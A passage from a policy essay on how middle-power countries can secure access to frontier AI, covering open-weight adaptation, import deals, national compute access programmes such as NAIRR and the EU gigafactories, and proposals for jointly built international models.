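Other countries have picked narrower niches. Bennett School (2026) describes Britain's Sovereign AI unit, which works like a venture capital fund and has invested in Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company. Britain is therefore paying to strengthen a national advantage in a company that grew out of Google DeepMind and was founded by Google's parent. Vietnam wants to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1 to 8 percent in ten years. That would bring it more business but not necessarily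 a chokepoint, since customers can switch suppliers unless Vietnam does something others can't.

### Adapting open weights

A country can adapt an open-weight model by downloading it, training it further on local languages, laws or medical records, and running it on its own servers. This avoids the huge cost of training a model from scratch, but the country has to wait for the original developer to release the next version. Leicht warns in *Import Imperatives* (February 2026) that Chinese companies may stop publishing their best models once other countries rely on them, and that American companies find it hard to earn money from models they give away.

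A country can run an AI model on its own soil without having anyone who understands it. In November 2026, BharatGen, an Indian programme that builds models for the country's languages, published a design for a sovereign AI system with IBM and the Indian cloud company NxtGen. BharatGen's leader, Ganesh Ramakrishnan, says in an AI Alliance article that a sovereign system has to be a "glass box", and that keeping it inside the country is not enough. By that standard, a ministry needs engineers who can inspect and change every part of the system it runs. Even then, the ministry is likely to need foreign chips, and BharatGen's own design was produced with an American company, IBM.

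### Importing frontier models

For countries that want the best models and can't build them, the remaining option is to buy. Leicht divides the risks for a buyer into three, each with its own remedy:

- The supplier raises prices or holds back its best version. A country can protect itself by making sure that its software works with several companies' models.
- The supplier runs short of compute and serves other customers first. Contracts with providers in several countries help, as do data centres at home.
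- The supplier or its government cuts off access altogether. A country can limit the damage with a secure data centre for its most sensitive work and a weaker, friendly developer to fall back on.

Leicht proposes "compute for access" as a way for a country to get better terms than an ordinary customer. American developers are short of computing power, and building data centres at home is slow and unpopular. A country would let them build on its land, and in return they would promise in writing to sell it the same models as they sell to Americans, at the same time. Leicht thinks a country that could get a gigawatt of data centres running within one to two years would have a strong offer. The companies would then have a reason to lobby Washington on the country's behalf.

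Deals with the United States and its AI companies have a poor record so far. OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt data centre in the United Arab Emirates in 2025, but Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the Emirates had struggled to get permission even to import the chips and were in no position to ask for more. In Norway, OpenAI partly withdrew from a similar project and Microsoft took it over. Britain signed a broad technology agreement with the United States, but American negotiators then brought up food safety standards, and OpenAI pulled back, citing energy prices and copyright. Leicht concludes that deals with companies are safer than deals with the US government, though OpenAI pulled back in two of his three examples.

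He also argues that the American cut-off of June 2026 did not show that such contracts are useless, because Americans lost the model too and a promise of equal access would have been kept. But Americans lost it only because Anthropic couldn't tell who was foreign. A company with better identity checks could have obeyed the order by cutting off only foreigners.

In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Under the program, the government invites groups of American companies to propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications for foreign buyers, and promises the companies help with finance and diplomacy. This makes American AI easier to buy, but the packages remain subject to export controls, which the Commerce Department also administers. A buyer worried about being cut off would need further protection,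 such as a contract with penalties or a way to retaliate.

Forethought suggests that a country could also protect itself by using a lot of frontier AI, which would make it an expensive customer to lose, and by buying shares in the developers once they go public, so that it would profit from their success. Both measures give the companies a reason to keep supplying the country, or at least soften the loss if supply ends, but neither binds the US government.

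Controlling a supply-chain chokepoint lets a country put pressure on Washington. *The Future's Not Set*, by guywj, repeats Judith Dada's list of examples from the Economist: Dutch lithography machines, Korean memory, Japanese chip-making equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data, and British talent and security expertise. Some of these give much more leverage than others. Nobody else can replace ASML's lithography machines for years, while Norwegian electricity competes with electricity from Texas. A country that acted alone would also invite retaliation in trade or defence, where the United States has far more leverage.

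### Leicht, Caffarra and the value of leverage

Leicht has long argued for some version of this bargain, but his confidence in the American side has fallen. In an early essay, *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, he compared countries that merely buy AI to weavers who felt rich on cheap factory yarn just before the power loom arrived. He argued that these countries needed a lasting part in the AI economy and some strategic leverage. By December 2025, in *Forging a Pax Silica*, he wanted allies to make industrial components with American AI in exchange for access to frontier AI, and he rejected national "moonshots" as expensive and dangerous.

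In February 2026 Leicht called an outright cut-off a "nuclear option" that would wreck America's credibility and its companies' business. That month Leicht and Ball (2026) argued in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers could compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. By May, a post listed on Leicht's blog, *Threading the Needle*, predicted that access would soon be "scarce and selective". He thought Washington imposed the June cut-off for domestic reasons, without seriously considering its allies.

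*The Moonshot* followed within days. It accepts that if frontier AI is decisive and the United States is unreliable, a country needs its own frontier model. Leicht still considered access deals the best realistic strategy, mainly because he couldn't imagine governments paying for the alternative. His later essay *Alliance Engine* returns to industry, proposing that European manufacturers form joint ventures with American AI companies, with government encouragement and looser rules on industrial data. Because each side would need the other, neither could easily exploit the other.

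Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, attacked this plan in October 2026 in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026). She says Leicht has skipped the central question of who controls the combined system once the model is inside the factory. American companies already dominate Europe's cloud computing, and she expects them to capture most of the value here too. She calls the plan "just more dependency, moved down a level from the cloud into the factory." She also rejects the term "middle power", which she thinks casts Europe as a supplicant before negotiations begin.

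Caffarra's alternative is for Europe to own the infrastructure. She had already argued in March 2026, in *Magical thinking won't make Europe an AI power*, that good data and engineering would not free Europe while its industry ran on American systems. She wants governments to steer demand to European suppliers, partly through public purchasing, because companies grow where they have customers. She has a stake in the outcome, since she chairs the EuroStack Industry Foundation, which campaigns for European digital infrastructure. Leicht objects that such preferences make firms use worse tools. As an example, he says French civil servants spend the first five minutes of each meeting failing to log in to a home-grown video service and then switch to a phone call.

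Much of this disagreement depends on which partner would find it harder to leave. Suppose a German turbine maker trains an American company's model on its designs and repair records. The turbine maker can't remove what the model has learned from them, while the American company can raise its prices next year. That supports Caffarra. But if the turbine maker keeps the data on its own servers and can switch to a competing model in a month, the American company has to keep offering good terms. Leicht himself recommends this kind of independence in *Import Imperatives*, and a joint venture that ties each side exclusively to the other would give it up.

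Caffarra is right that Leicht's bargain needs much stronger guarantees, written into contracts, than a shared interest in growth. Her own plan is weaker on timing. European cloud companies would take years to replace American ones, and they would fill their data centres with Nvidia chips in the meantime. A government could follow her advice on data and purchasing and still buy American frontier models while it waits.

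### A worked example

Marland is an invented country of 15 million people with an annual GDP of $800 billion. It has spare hydropower, one small AI developer, and a company that makes vacuum pumps for most of the world's advanced chip factories. The government is willing to spend $8 billion on AI over four years.

A frontier model is out of the question, since Leicht's $500 billion is more than 60 times the budget. So is paying for a gigawatt of compute, which would cost about $50 billion at his prices. A 20-megawatt data centre with about 11,000 chips would cost roughly $1 billion, enough to run models for the army, the tax office and the hospitals. The budget might then look like this in two of Carnegie's scenarios:

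| Spending over four years | Chokepoint World | Adopt for Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Government data centre | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Engineers to test models and switch between them | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Power lines for a gigawatt site that a foreign company pays for | $3 billion | none |
| Expanding the pump maker and keeping it in Marland's hands | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
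| A share in an allied fallback developer | $1 billion | none |
| Adapting open weights and bringing AI into firms and hospitals | $1 billion | $6 billion |

The two plans have $3 billion of spending in common, counting the smaller figure in each row. Marland can spend that now, without knowing which scenario it faces. Most of the rest can wait until the government sees whether open models are keeping up and whether the United States restricts access again. The power lines are an exception, because a developer that needs a site within two years will go elsewhere if Marland has not started work on them.

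Whether to build them depends on how likely Chokepoint World is and how likely the hosting contract is to hold. Suppose that in Chokepoint World, losing access to the best models would cost Marland half a percent of its output. That is $4 billion a year, or $16 billion over four years. If hosting the data centre has a 50 percent chance of preventing the loss, it is worth $8 billion in that world and, for simplicity, nothing in the other. The $3 billion is then worth spending if Marland thinks Chokepoint World is more than 37.5 percent likely. But if the contract has only a 20 percent chance of holding, hosting is worth $3.2 billion in Chokepoint World, and Marland would have to be 94 percent sure of that world to justify building. In that case, it would do better to spend the money on its pumps.

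## Running a compute access programme

Marland, the invented country with $8 billion to spend, could afford its own data centre, but a university department or a start-up usually can't. Frontier developers train on clusters of 100,000 AI chips. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four chips at a time, and 85 percent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing.

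Governments try to narrow this gap with compute access programmes, which give researchers and firms computing power they could not buy themselves. Four of the best known are the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States, the AI Research Resource (AIRR) in Britain, the European Union's AI factories and planned gigafactories, and the IndiaAI Mission.

### Own, borrow or rent

Britain mostly owns its chips. The government paid for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and for Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge with Intel chips. In India, private cloud companies rent out chips at prices they have agreed with the government, which pays up to 40 percent of the user's bill.

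The American programme relies mostly on borrowed computing power. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) runs it with more than 25 private partners, combining time on federal research machines with donations from companies. *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) reports that one donor, the cloud company Voltage Park, pledged a million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips.

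The EU is moving from owning computing capacity to renting it. Its 19 AI factories are centres built around publicly funded supercomputers. For the much larger gigafactories, private consortia will own the machines and governments will buy time on them.

| Programme | Where the chips come from | Size | Price to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot | Federal machines and company donations | About 5,000 H100-equivalents early on | Free |
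| UK AIRR | State-funded machines at two universities | About 6,500 chips in 2025 | Free for accepted projects |
| EU AI factories | State-funded supercomputers | 19 sites in 16 countries | Free support for small firms |
| EU gigafactories | Private sites that sell time to governments | At least 600,000 chips planned | Governments will decide |
| IndiaAI Mission | Private cloud companies | About 38,000 chips in early 2026 | About 65 rupees ($0.70) an hour |

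Whether owning chips is cheaper than renting them depends on how much they are used. Woodward and Rogoyski's price for a 100,000-chip cluster works out at about $40,000 per chip. At $2 an hour, that would rent a chip for 20,000 hours, or 2.3 years of continuous use. If an owned chip is idle half the time, the government takes 4.6 years to break even, before counting electricity and staff, and by then the chip is well out of date.

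The early NAIRR pilot shows how much the age of chips affects a programme's computing power. *The NAIRR Pilot*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the pilot's machines held about 29,000 graphics chips, 27,500 ordinary processors and six specialised systems. Together they had the power of roughly 5,000 H100s, so the average graphics chip had at most about a sixth of the power of an H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. A chip count alone hides this difference. Canada's national programme avoids the problem by rating each chip model on its performance and allocating units based on those ratings instead of allocating chips (Digital Research Alliance of Canada, 2025).

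Renting lets a government switch to newer chips every year or two, but the supplier may raise prices or find a better customer. Borrowing costs the least and gives the least control, since a donor can decide not to give again. A government with steady demand from universities has good reason to own enough chips to meet that demand and rent any others it needs.

### Who may apply

NAIRR accepts teams at eligible organisations physically based in the United States, including universities, start-ups and small businesses. Most of its resources are open to non-US citizens. According to the NAIRR Pilot, the project must have an AI component, and the team must use its compute hours within 12 months and make its research products open.

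These rules suit a research project better than a company that hopes to become an AI developer. The company will need more compute for its second model than for its first, and it can't plan the second around compute hours it may not get. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) looked at access programmes run by companies and other providers and found none that offered long-term access with automatic renewal. Researchers have to apply again when a project ends or their credits run out.

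Formal eligibility is also a poor guide to who applies. A professor at a rich university has colleagues who know how to write the proposal and engineers who can get the code running on an unfamiliar machine. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* asks whether national programmes will reach institutions with fewer resources, and whether researchers there know how to use them. Part of NSF's answer is a $100 million programme that will start with ten state and regional hubs (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). That is about $10 million per hub, which has to cover training people as well as computing.

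### Dividing up the hours

An applicant sends NAIRR a proposal of under three pages. At least two reviewers read it in a round held about once a month. A committee then matches the chosen projects to machines, sometimes granting fewer hours than the team requested. The NAIRR Pilot (2025) tells applicants to expect an answer within three months. NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the committee moves a project to another machine if the one the team wants is full.

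Every organisation that provides resources, including the companies, has a seat on the matching committee. This could deter a researcher who wants to look for flaws in a donor's product. NAIRR partly addresses this by letting applicants who ask only for government-funded resources keep their proposals hidden from the non-government partners.

Peer review works well for choosing good science but less well for deciding how large awards should be, and award size has more influence on whether a programme produces new developers.

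### One large model or 4,400 small projects

Suppose a government has enough compute to train one model with 70 billion parameters (another word for weights) on 15 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. So

operations = 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴.

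An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on paper. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second is a reasonable assumption. At that speed the job takes

6.3 × 10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 4.4 million chip-hours.

At $2 per chip-hour, this training run would cost about $9 million. It would take six months on 1,000 chips or about six weeks on 4,000. The estimate is somewhat optimistic, since Meta reported using 6.4 million chip-hours to train a model of this size on about this much text in 2024. The estimate also leaves out failed runs and experiments. If those took three times as many hours as the final run, compute for the whole project would cost $35 million.

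The same 4.4 million hours would serve about 4,400 projects of 1,000 hours each. A thousand hours gives a team 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, enough to train a model of 3.5 billion parameters from scratch on 70 billion tokens, or to train an existing 70-billion-parameter model further on 3.4 billion tokens, roughly 25,000 books. Either could be very useful to a hospital group or a university in a country with its own language.

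None of these projects would produce a developer that could replace a foreign supplier. Most would adapt another developer's weights and depend on that developer for the next version. The large run can produce one independent developer if the team is good and gets compute again the following year. If the team fails, the country has used all of the programme's compute on one failed project.

Small projects are still where most of the people come from who could run a large one. Suppose one project in 500 grows into a team that could train a large model. The country would then have about nine such teams and no hours left for any of them. Dividing the hours into stages avoids both problems:

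| Stage | Projects | Chip-hours each | Total hours | What each project could train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million | 3.5 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens |
| Growth | 14 | 100,000 | 1.4 million | 5 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens |
| Scale | 2 | 1 million | 2 million | 16 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens |

Teams that do well at one stage can apply for the next. The country ends up with two modest models trained from scratch, a dozen teams with experience of a serious training run, and a thousand smaller projects. A government should put most of its compute hours into the later stages if it mainly wants more independent developers, and into the first stage if it mainly wants diffusion.

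Real programmes have made very different choices. CSET estimated that the early NAIRR pilot allocated a total of 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations to AI projects, about half of what the single 70-billion-parameter model would need. This was also less than 3 percent of what the machines could do in a year at full speed, so AI projects were limited more by how much of the machines they could use than by the number of chips.

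South Korea concentrates its compute. A thousand B200 chips provide 4.4 million chip-hours in six months, so each of the three remaining national teams would get enough to train the example model, and probably two, because B200s are much faster than H100s. India's programme, the IndiaAI Mission, serves students and small start-ups, but it also concentrated 4,096 H100s on one start-up, Sarvam. Those chips provide about 18 million chip-hours every six months. In 2026 Sarvam released models of 30 and 105 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch. This is the clearest case of public compute helping to create an independent developer, though Sarvam already had private investors and an experienced team, and might have built the models without the subsidy, but more slowly.

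### What users pay

When compute is free, users have to wait for it. They also have little reason to give back hours they don't need, or to spend a week making their code run twice as fast. A small charge discourages waste, but it excludes researchers who have no cloud budget. A programme can prevent much of the same waste by releasing the second half of a team's hours only after the team has used the first.

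India's price of about 65 rupees an hour would reduce the compute bill for the example model to roughly $3 million, which a start-up with investors could afford but a typical university group could not. Under this kind of subsidy, officials do not have to choose which firms get compute, because that depends on demand. But the firms with the most money can buy the most subsidised hours unless the government limits how many each firm can buy.

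In Europe's gigafactory tender, bidders must quote an hourly price for each type of chip for the whole contract, and cheaper bids score higher. Governments may give away or resell the hours they buy. They pay every quarter for hours already delivered, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), preliminary slides from the EU's joint supercomputing body. Paying after delivery protects taxpayers if a site opens late or never opens, but protects them less well against falling prices. If the market rate halves during a five-year fixed-price contract, the public will pay twice what a private customer pays, so governments would do better to sign several short contracts than a single long one.

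### Safety and security conditions

A shared machine holds its users' data and, increasingly, models worth stealing. In its application instructions, NAIRR asks teams to declare any export-controlled code, proprietary data or personal health information, so that it can place them on a suitable machine. Under the stricter rules in the gigafactory slides, operators must keep all data in the EU and screen their users, who have to come from a list of like-minded countries. EuroHPC JU must approve access in advance for a high-risk user from any other country.

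These conditions protect the machine and its data more than they protect the public from the models people train on it. NAIRR's rule that research products must be open is sensible for nearly all the work it supports, but it could lead a team to publish a model that turned out to be good at designing toxins, and one such publication is enough to do harm. A programme can keep the rule and add an exception that lets the team and the funder withhold a dangerous result.

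Public programmes have an advantage here because they know how many chips each user has and can pause a job. They can set requirements that are light for a 1,000-hour project and increase with project size. For example, any team that wants a million chip-hours or more might have to protect its weights against theft and let outsiders test the model before release. This rule would apply to two of the 1,016 projects in the staged plan above.

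### Judging success

Most programmes report how many people they have helped. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NAIRR supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. NSF counts over 800 research projects, and its earlier *NAIRR at 2 years* reports more than 600 teams and 6,000 students. These figures cover different dates and count different things, so they can't show how fast the programme is growing.

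NSF also describes what some of the teams did. One used 134 million images with descriptions to train a model to recognise crop pests. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette showed that an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting malicious code. Cornell researchers built a test of how well AI can untie simulated knots and presented it at a leading conference. These examples are good evidence that the teams used the hours for real research, including security research that a commercial developer might have preferred not to do, but they don't show how much of the work would have happened without the programme.

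*After the Award* (2026) points out that a programme can count a grant of credits as access even when the researcher never manages to activate it, or can't use the account with the data the project needs. It proposes tracking whether each award is activated, stays in use and leads to research output. Frontier AI laboratories ran six of the ten access routes that met its criteria, and only one was a public agency's compute allocation. Academics who want to study the strongest models therefore still depend largely on the companies that make them.

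For a programme meant to create more independent developers, a useful annual report would include:

- hours requested, awarded and actually used, adjusted for the performance of the chips
- the share that went to the ten largest users
- papers and released models, with a note of which models the teams trained from scratch
- firms that still exist two years later, and whose chips they use by then

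None of the four programmes has published all of this, though Canada's does publish GPU demand against supply, which shows how many good requests it has to cut. None has published an evaluation that compares successful applicants with similar ones who just missed out. NAIRR could do this with little extra work, because its reviewers already assess every proposal. If the teams just above the cutoff produced no more models or firms than those just below it, the compute would have made little difference to them.

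The lack of evaluation makes a programme easier to cut. Britain's new government shelved £500 million of planned spending on AIRR in August 2024, then announced in January 2025 that it would expand the programme twentyfold by 2030. NAIRR's pilot was due to expire in January 2026 (GovExec, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, 2026), and NSF is now turning it into a permanent programme. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) noted that Congress had not fully authorised or funded NAIRR as of June 2025. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to coordinate NAIRR, run its website and support its users. The award gives the programme a permanent staff, but its chips must still come from other budgets and donors.

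### Europe's gigafactories

The EU's next step is far larger than anything tried in the other three programmes. On 30 July 2026, EuroHPC JU opened a tender for up to seven gigafactories. Four medium sites would each have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips, and three large ones at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (2026) reports that the seven sites together would more than double the EU's AI compute.

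The gigafactories would still be modest next to the largest American sites. Measured in H100-equivalents, the unit used in the preliminary slides, all seven at their minimum full size would together have about half the computing power that Epoch AI's figures imply for SpaceX's Colossus 2 in November 2026.

One large site could still train a frontier model. A single developer using all 100,000 chips for three months could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the threshold for such a model in Californian law. This would take 216 million chip-hours, worth over $400 million at $2 each. Europe would have to give one developer the whole site for those three months while thousands of start-ups and researchers waited.

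The budget is up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private money. The public part builds up as follows:

| | Each of 4 medium sites | Each of 3 large sites | All 7 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU money, first phase | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| EU money, expansion | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |
| Matching money from member states | €500 million | €1 billion | €5 billion |

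Only the first €1 billion of EU money is firm. The €4 billion for the expansion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which begins in 2028 and which the member states have not yet agreed on. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that 18 member states have joined the purchase.

With matching money, the first phase has about €2 billion to spend. At €2 per chip-hour, that would buy a billion chip-hours, enough to train the example model about 230 times. This is a lot of compute for European universities and start-ups. But the sites must have a total of at least 220,000 chips when they open, so the public would be buying only about half a year of their combined capacity, and the owners have to find other customers for the rest.

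Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains why those customers may be the companies that Europe wants to depend on less. The tender lets large foreign cloud companies be anchor customers, the early customers big enough to make a site financially viable. These companies can keep control of the capacity they rent, and the services they sell from it may fall outside the tender's sovereignty conditions. European data centre owners already lease much of their new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because those contracts pay back the investment faster.

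A subsidy meant for new developers could therefore lower the risk of building data centres for the incumbents. The defence is that a half-empty site would go bankrupt, and that governments get their own hours regardless of who rents the rest. EuroHPC JU also requires a site with a few dominant customers to show how and by when it will attract more European ones. That requirement would be stronger if it included numerical limits, such as a cap on any one customer's share after three years.

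The entry rules favour established companies too. A bidding group needs an average yearly turnover above €200 million and experience of building and running an AI data centre of at least five megawatts. These requirements are reasonable for a project that costs €4–5 billion, and a start-up can still join a larger partner. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes one such group, in which Nokia and the telecoms company Telia are bidding with Verda, Nscale and Skeleton.

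The process has been slow. The European Commission announced the underlying investment plan in February 2025, as Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories* notes. EuroHPC JU originally planned the tender for "February 2026 or later", and published it at the end of July with a deadline of 12 November. In late October, after no bids had arrived, the deadline moved to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids three weeks before the deadline is weak evidence of low interest, since companies often submit complex bids at the last moment.

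The next delay came from the governments. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) shows that the deadline for the medium sites has moved again, to 4 February 2027, so that member states can finish their budget procedures. The tender for the large sites kept its December date. Winners have up to 18 months to open their sites, so the medium sites will probably start work in the second half of 2028, about three and a half years after the announcement. If the cost of a frontier training run kept growing 3.5-fold a year, a budget that covered one run at the time of the announcement would cover about an eightieth of one when the medium sites opened.

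EuroHPC JU has reduced the risk of ageing chips by splitting the project into two phases and letting the owners update the technology for the second. It has not ended the dependence on American suppliers. According to *EU launches AI gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, the Commission signed letters of intent to secure hardware from AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, which gives buyers some choice of supplier, but all three are American.

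The slides therefore require the core infrastructure to be immune from foreign governments' interference but, awkwardly, also require an operator using American chips to guarantee that it complies with any US restrictions on their use. A gigafactory can keep European data under European law, but the US government would still have some influence over who uses the machines. In *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), the European AI Forum, which represents over 3,000 AI companies, supports the sites so that European firms won't be "solely dependent" on foreign technology providers. The tender could achieve that weaker goal, since it would add European owners to the companies that rent out compute.

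### Access for countries without their own chips

Most countries have no programme on this scale, and many have no advanced AI chips for rent. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), by Vili Lehdonvirta, Boxi Wu and Zoe Hawkins, surveyed the data centres of the biggest cloud companies and sorted countries into a "Compute North" with chips suited to training advanced models, a "Compute South" with chips better suited to running them, and "Compute Deserts" with neither. Their later work found AI chips for rent in only about 30 countries. The survey covers public clouds, so it misses private clusters and university machines, but those are rarely open to outside start-ups.

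*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) separates three kinds of control: whether the data centre is on the country's territory, whether a domestic company owns it, and whether a domestic company designed its chips. A Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands gives the Dutch government only the first. A Dutch-owned AI gigafactory there would give it the first two. Almost no country can get the third. A government that announces "sovereign compute" should say which of the three it means, because each protects against a different way of being cut off.

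The location of the chips hardly matters technically for training a model. A team in Nairobi can train on machines in Finland and download the weights, after which it no longer needs those machines. The obstacle is permission, because NAIRR requires its users to work through organisations in the United States, and the gigafactories will admit users only from approved countries unless EuroHPC JU makes an exception. Rich countries could help create developers elsewhere by setting aside, say, 2 percent of their public hours for outsiders. If they had a billion chip-hours, that would be 20 million, enough to train more than four of the example models.

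In 2024 a UN advisory body on AI recommended a global fund and a network of centres to share compute, data and training. Secretary-General António Guterres has since suggested a target of $3 billion for the fund. Half of that would buy 750 million chip-hours at $2 each, or about 86,000 chips running for a year. That is plenty for thousands of research projects and several good regional models, but less than one large gigafactory would supply in a year. The fund would depend on voluntary donations, and donors would want a say in who gets the compute.

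Africa's largest effort so far is commercial. Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, is installing Nvidia chips in South Africa and plans to expand to Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found no documented programme that gives researchers access to these chips. They may therefore help African banks and telecoms companies long before they help an African university. Governments or donors could change this without building a data centre by buying a fixed number of hours from Cassava each year, as the EU plans to do with its gigafactories.

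A jointly owned regional facility would give its members more control, but they would have to agree on a host country, which would have some hold over the machine through its courts, police and power grid. Europe's supercomputers show that such an arrangement can work. *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) lists 12 machines deployed so far for users across EuroHPC JU's member countries. But EuroHPC JU has a central budget and a common court, which the African Union mostly lacks. A smaller group of neighbours could start with a contract that guarantees each member a share of the hours proportional to its payment, names a court outside the host country for disputes, and requires copies of each member's models and data to be stored in that member's own country. If the host then cut off a neighbour, the neighbour would lose its remaining hours but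 keep everything it had already trained.

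## Building models jointly across countries

Neighbouring countries that share a supercomputer can each use their own hours as they like, but if they train one model together, they also have to agree on what to train, who keeps the weights and who may use them. Agreeing saves them a lot of money, because they can split the cost of training, which is the same whether one country uses the model or twenty. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. Countries can train a model together and still each run it themselves.

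In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Jacob Taylor and Joshua Tan, who campaign for publicly owned AI, say they think shared base models would let national laboratories and firms move up to 70 percent of their pretraining money to other work, such as adapting models and finding users. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Four equal partners would each save 75 percent if a joint project cost no more than a national one, but joint projects usually cost more. Defence economists have a rule of thumb that the total cost of a jointly developed weapon grows with the square root of the number of partners. By that rule, four countries together pay twice what one would pay alone, so each saves half, and it takes about eleven partners for each to save 70 percent.

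### Five designs

Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Airbus for AI*, propose a "Public AI Company" modelled on the European aircraft maker. Each country would nominate a body, perhaps a company such as Mistral or a public laboratory such as Japan's RIKEN. The joint company would train base models and sell access through one API. The national bodies would adapt the models to local languages and run them in their own countries. Tan and colleagues would start with about four laboratories, and think ten people could build a first product in three months from existing open models, with about $150,000 of computing.

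The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has called for a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for such a research institution, which would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years. The founders would be EU countries and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Governments would set the strategy but not choose which programmes to fund, because ministers might favour their own countries' industries.

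Under what Brookings calls "modular sovereignty", countries share only the work that needs scale, such as large training runs, and keep national control of applications. Each member's benefits depend on its contribution, and members may still work with American or Chinese firms.

The other two designs would also restrict AI development outside the joint project. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, want to allow advanced AI training at only one highly secure site in the world. Cloud companies would block large training runs elsewhere, and members would deny chips to countries that stayed out. The plan is meant to prevent a catastrophe and has little to do with making middle powers independent. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) also proposes a near-monopoly, led by the United States and eight other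 democracies. Its structure is based on Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites.

| | Airbus for AI | CERN for AI | Modular sovereignty | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Governments and investors | EU, member states, companies | Members, in money, energy, data or purchases | Member states | Members, in proportion to shares |
| Where the computers stand | Members' own sites | Member countries | Shared and national sites | One secure site, perhaps in Singapore | Half in the US, half in other founding countries |
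| Who holds the weights | Anyone for base models, national bodies for adapted ones | The institution | Members, according to contribution | The consortium | Founders, each with an encrypted part |
| Votes | Still open | Partly by investment | Supermajority for major spending | Left to a treaty | US 52%, two-thirds for major decisions |
| Who may use the result | Anyone | Full members most, partial members less | Contributors | All signatories | Members, and outsiders who obey the rules |
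| Training by others | Legal | Legal | Legal | Illegal above 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval above 10²⁷ |

The thousandfold difference in the last row matters a great deal to a smaller country. MAGIC's limit would outlaw even a national model with 70 billion parameters, which needs about six times as much computing as the limit allows. Under Forethought's limit, a single developer could still use one of Europe's large planned gigafactories for three months.

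### How Intelsat shared control

In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up Intelsat under interim agreements, which they replaced in 1973. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the terms.

| | From 1964 | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | At most 40% |
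| Manager | COMSAT, an American company | Intelsat itself, after a transition to 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Forbidden | Possible, after a set procedure |

Votes followed expected use, which the members estimated from international telephone traffic. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17 percent between them, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion to make room. (Shrinking 60.1 percent by 17 percent gives 49.9, so the true starting share was probably nearer 61.)

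With a simple majority, the United States could have decided everything alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision therefore needed another 12.5 percentage points of the vote from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 between them, so at least one European government had to agree. If a dispute over budgets, contracts or launches lasted 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 points, which allowed the United States and those three countries to outvote Europe. Members rarely used these rules and took most decisions unanimously.

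The United States initially got the terms it wanted by promising to renegotiate them later. It wanted a quick success in the space race and got one. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so they accepted a weak position for a few years in return for a better one afterwards.

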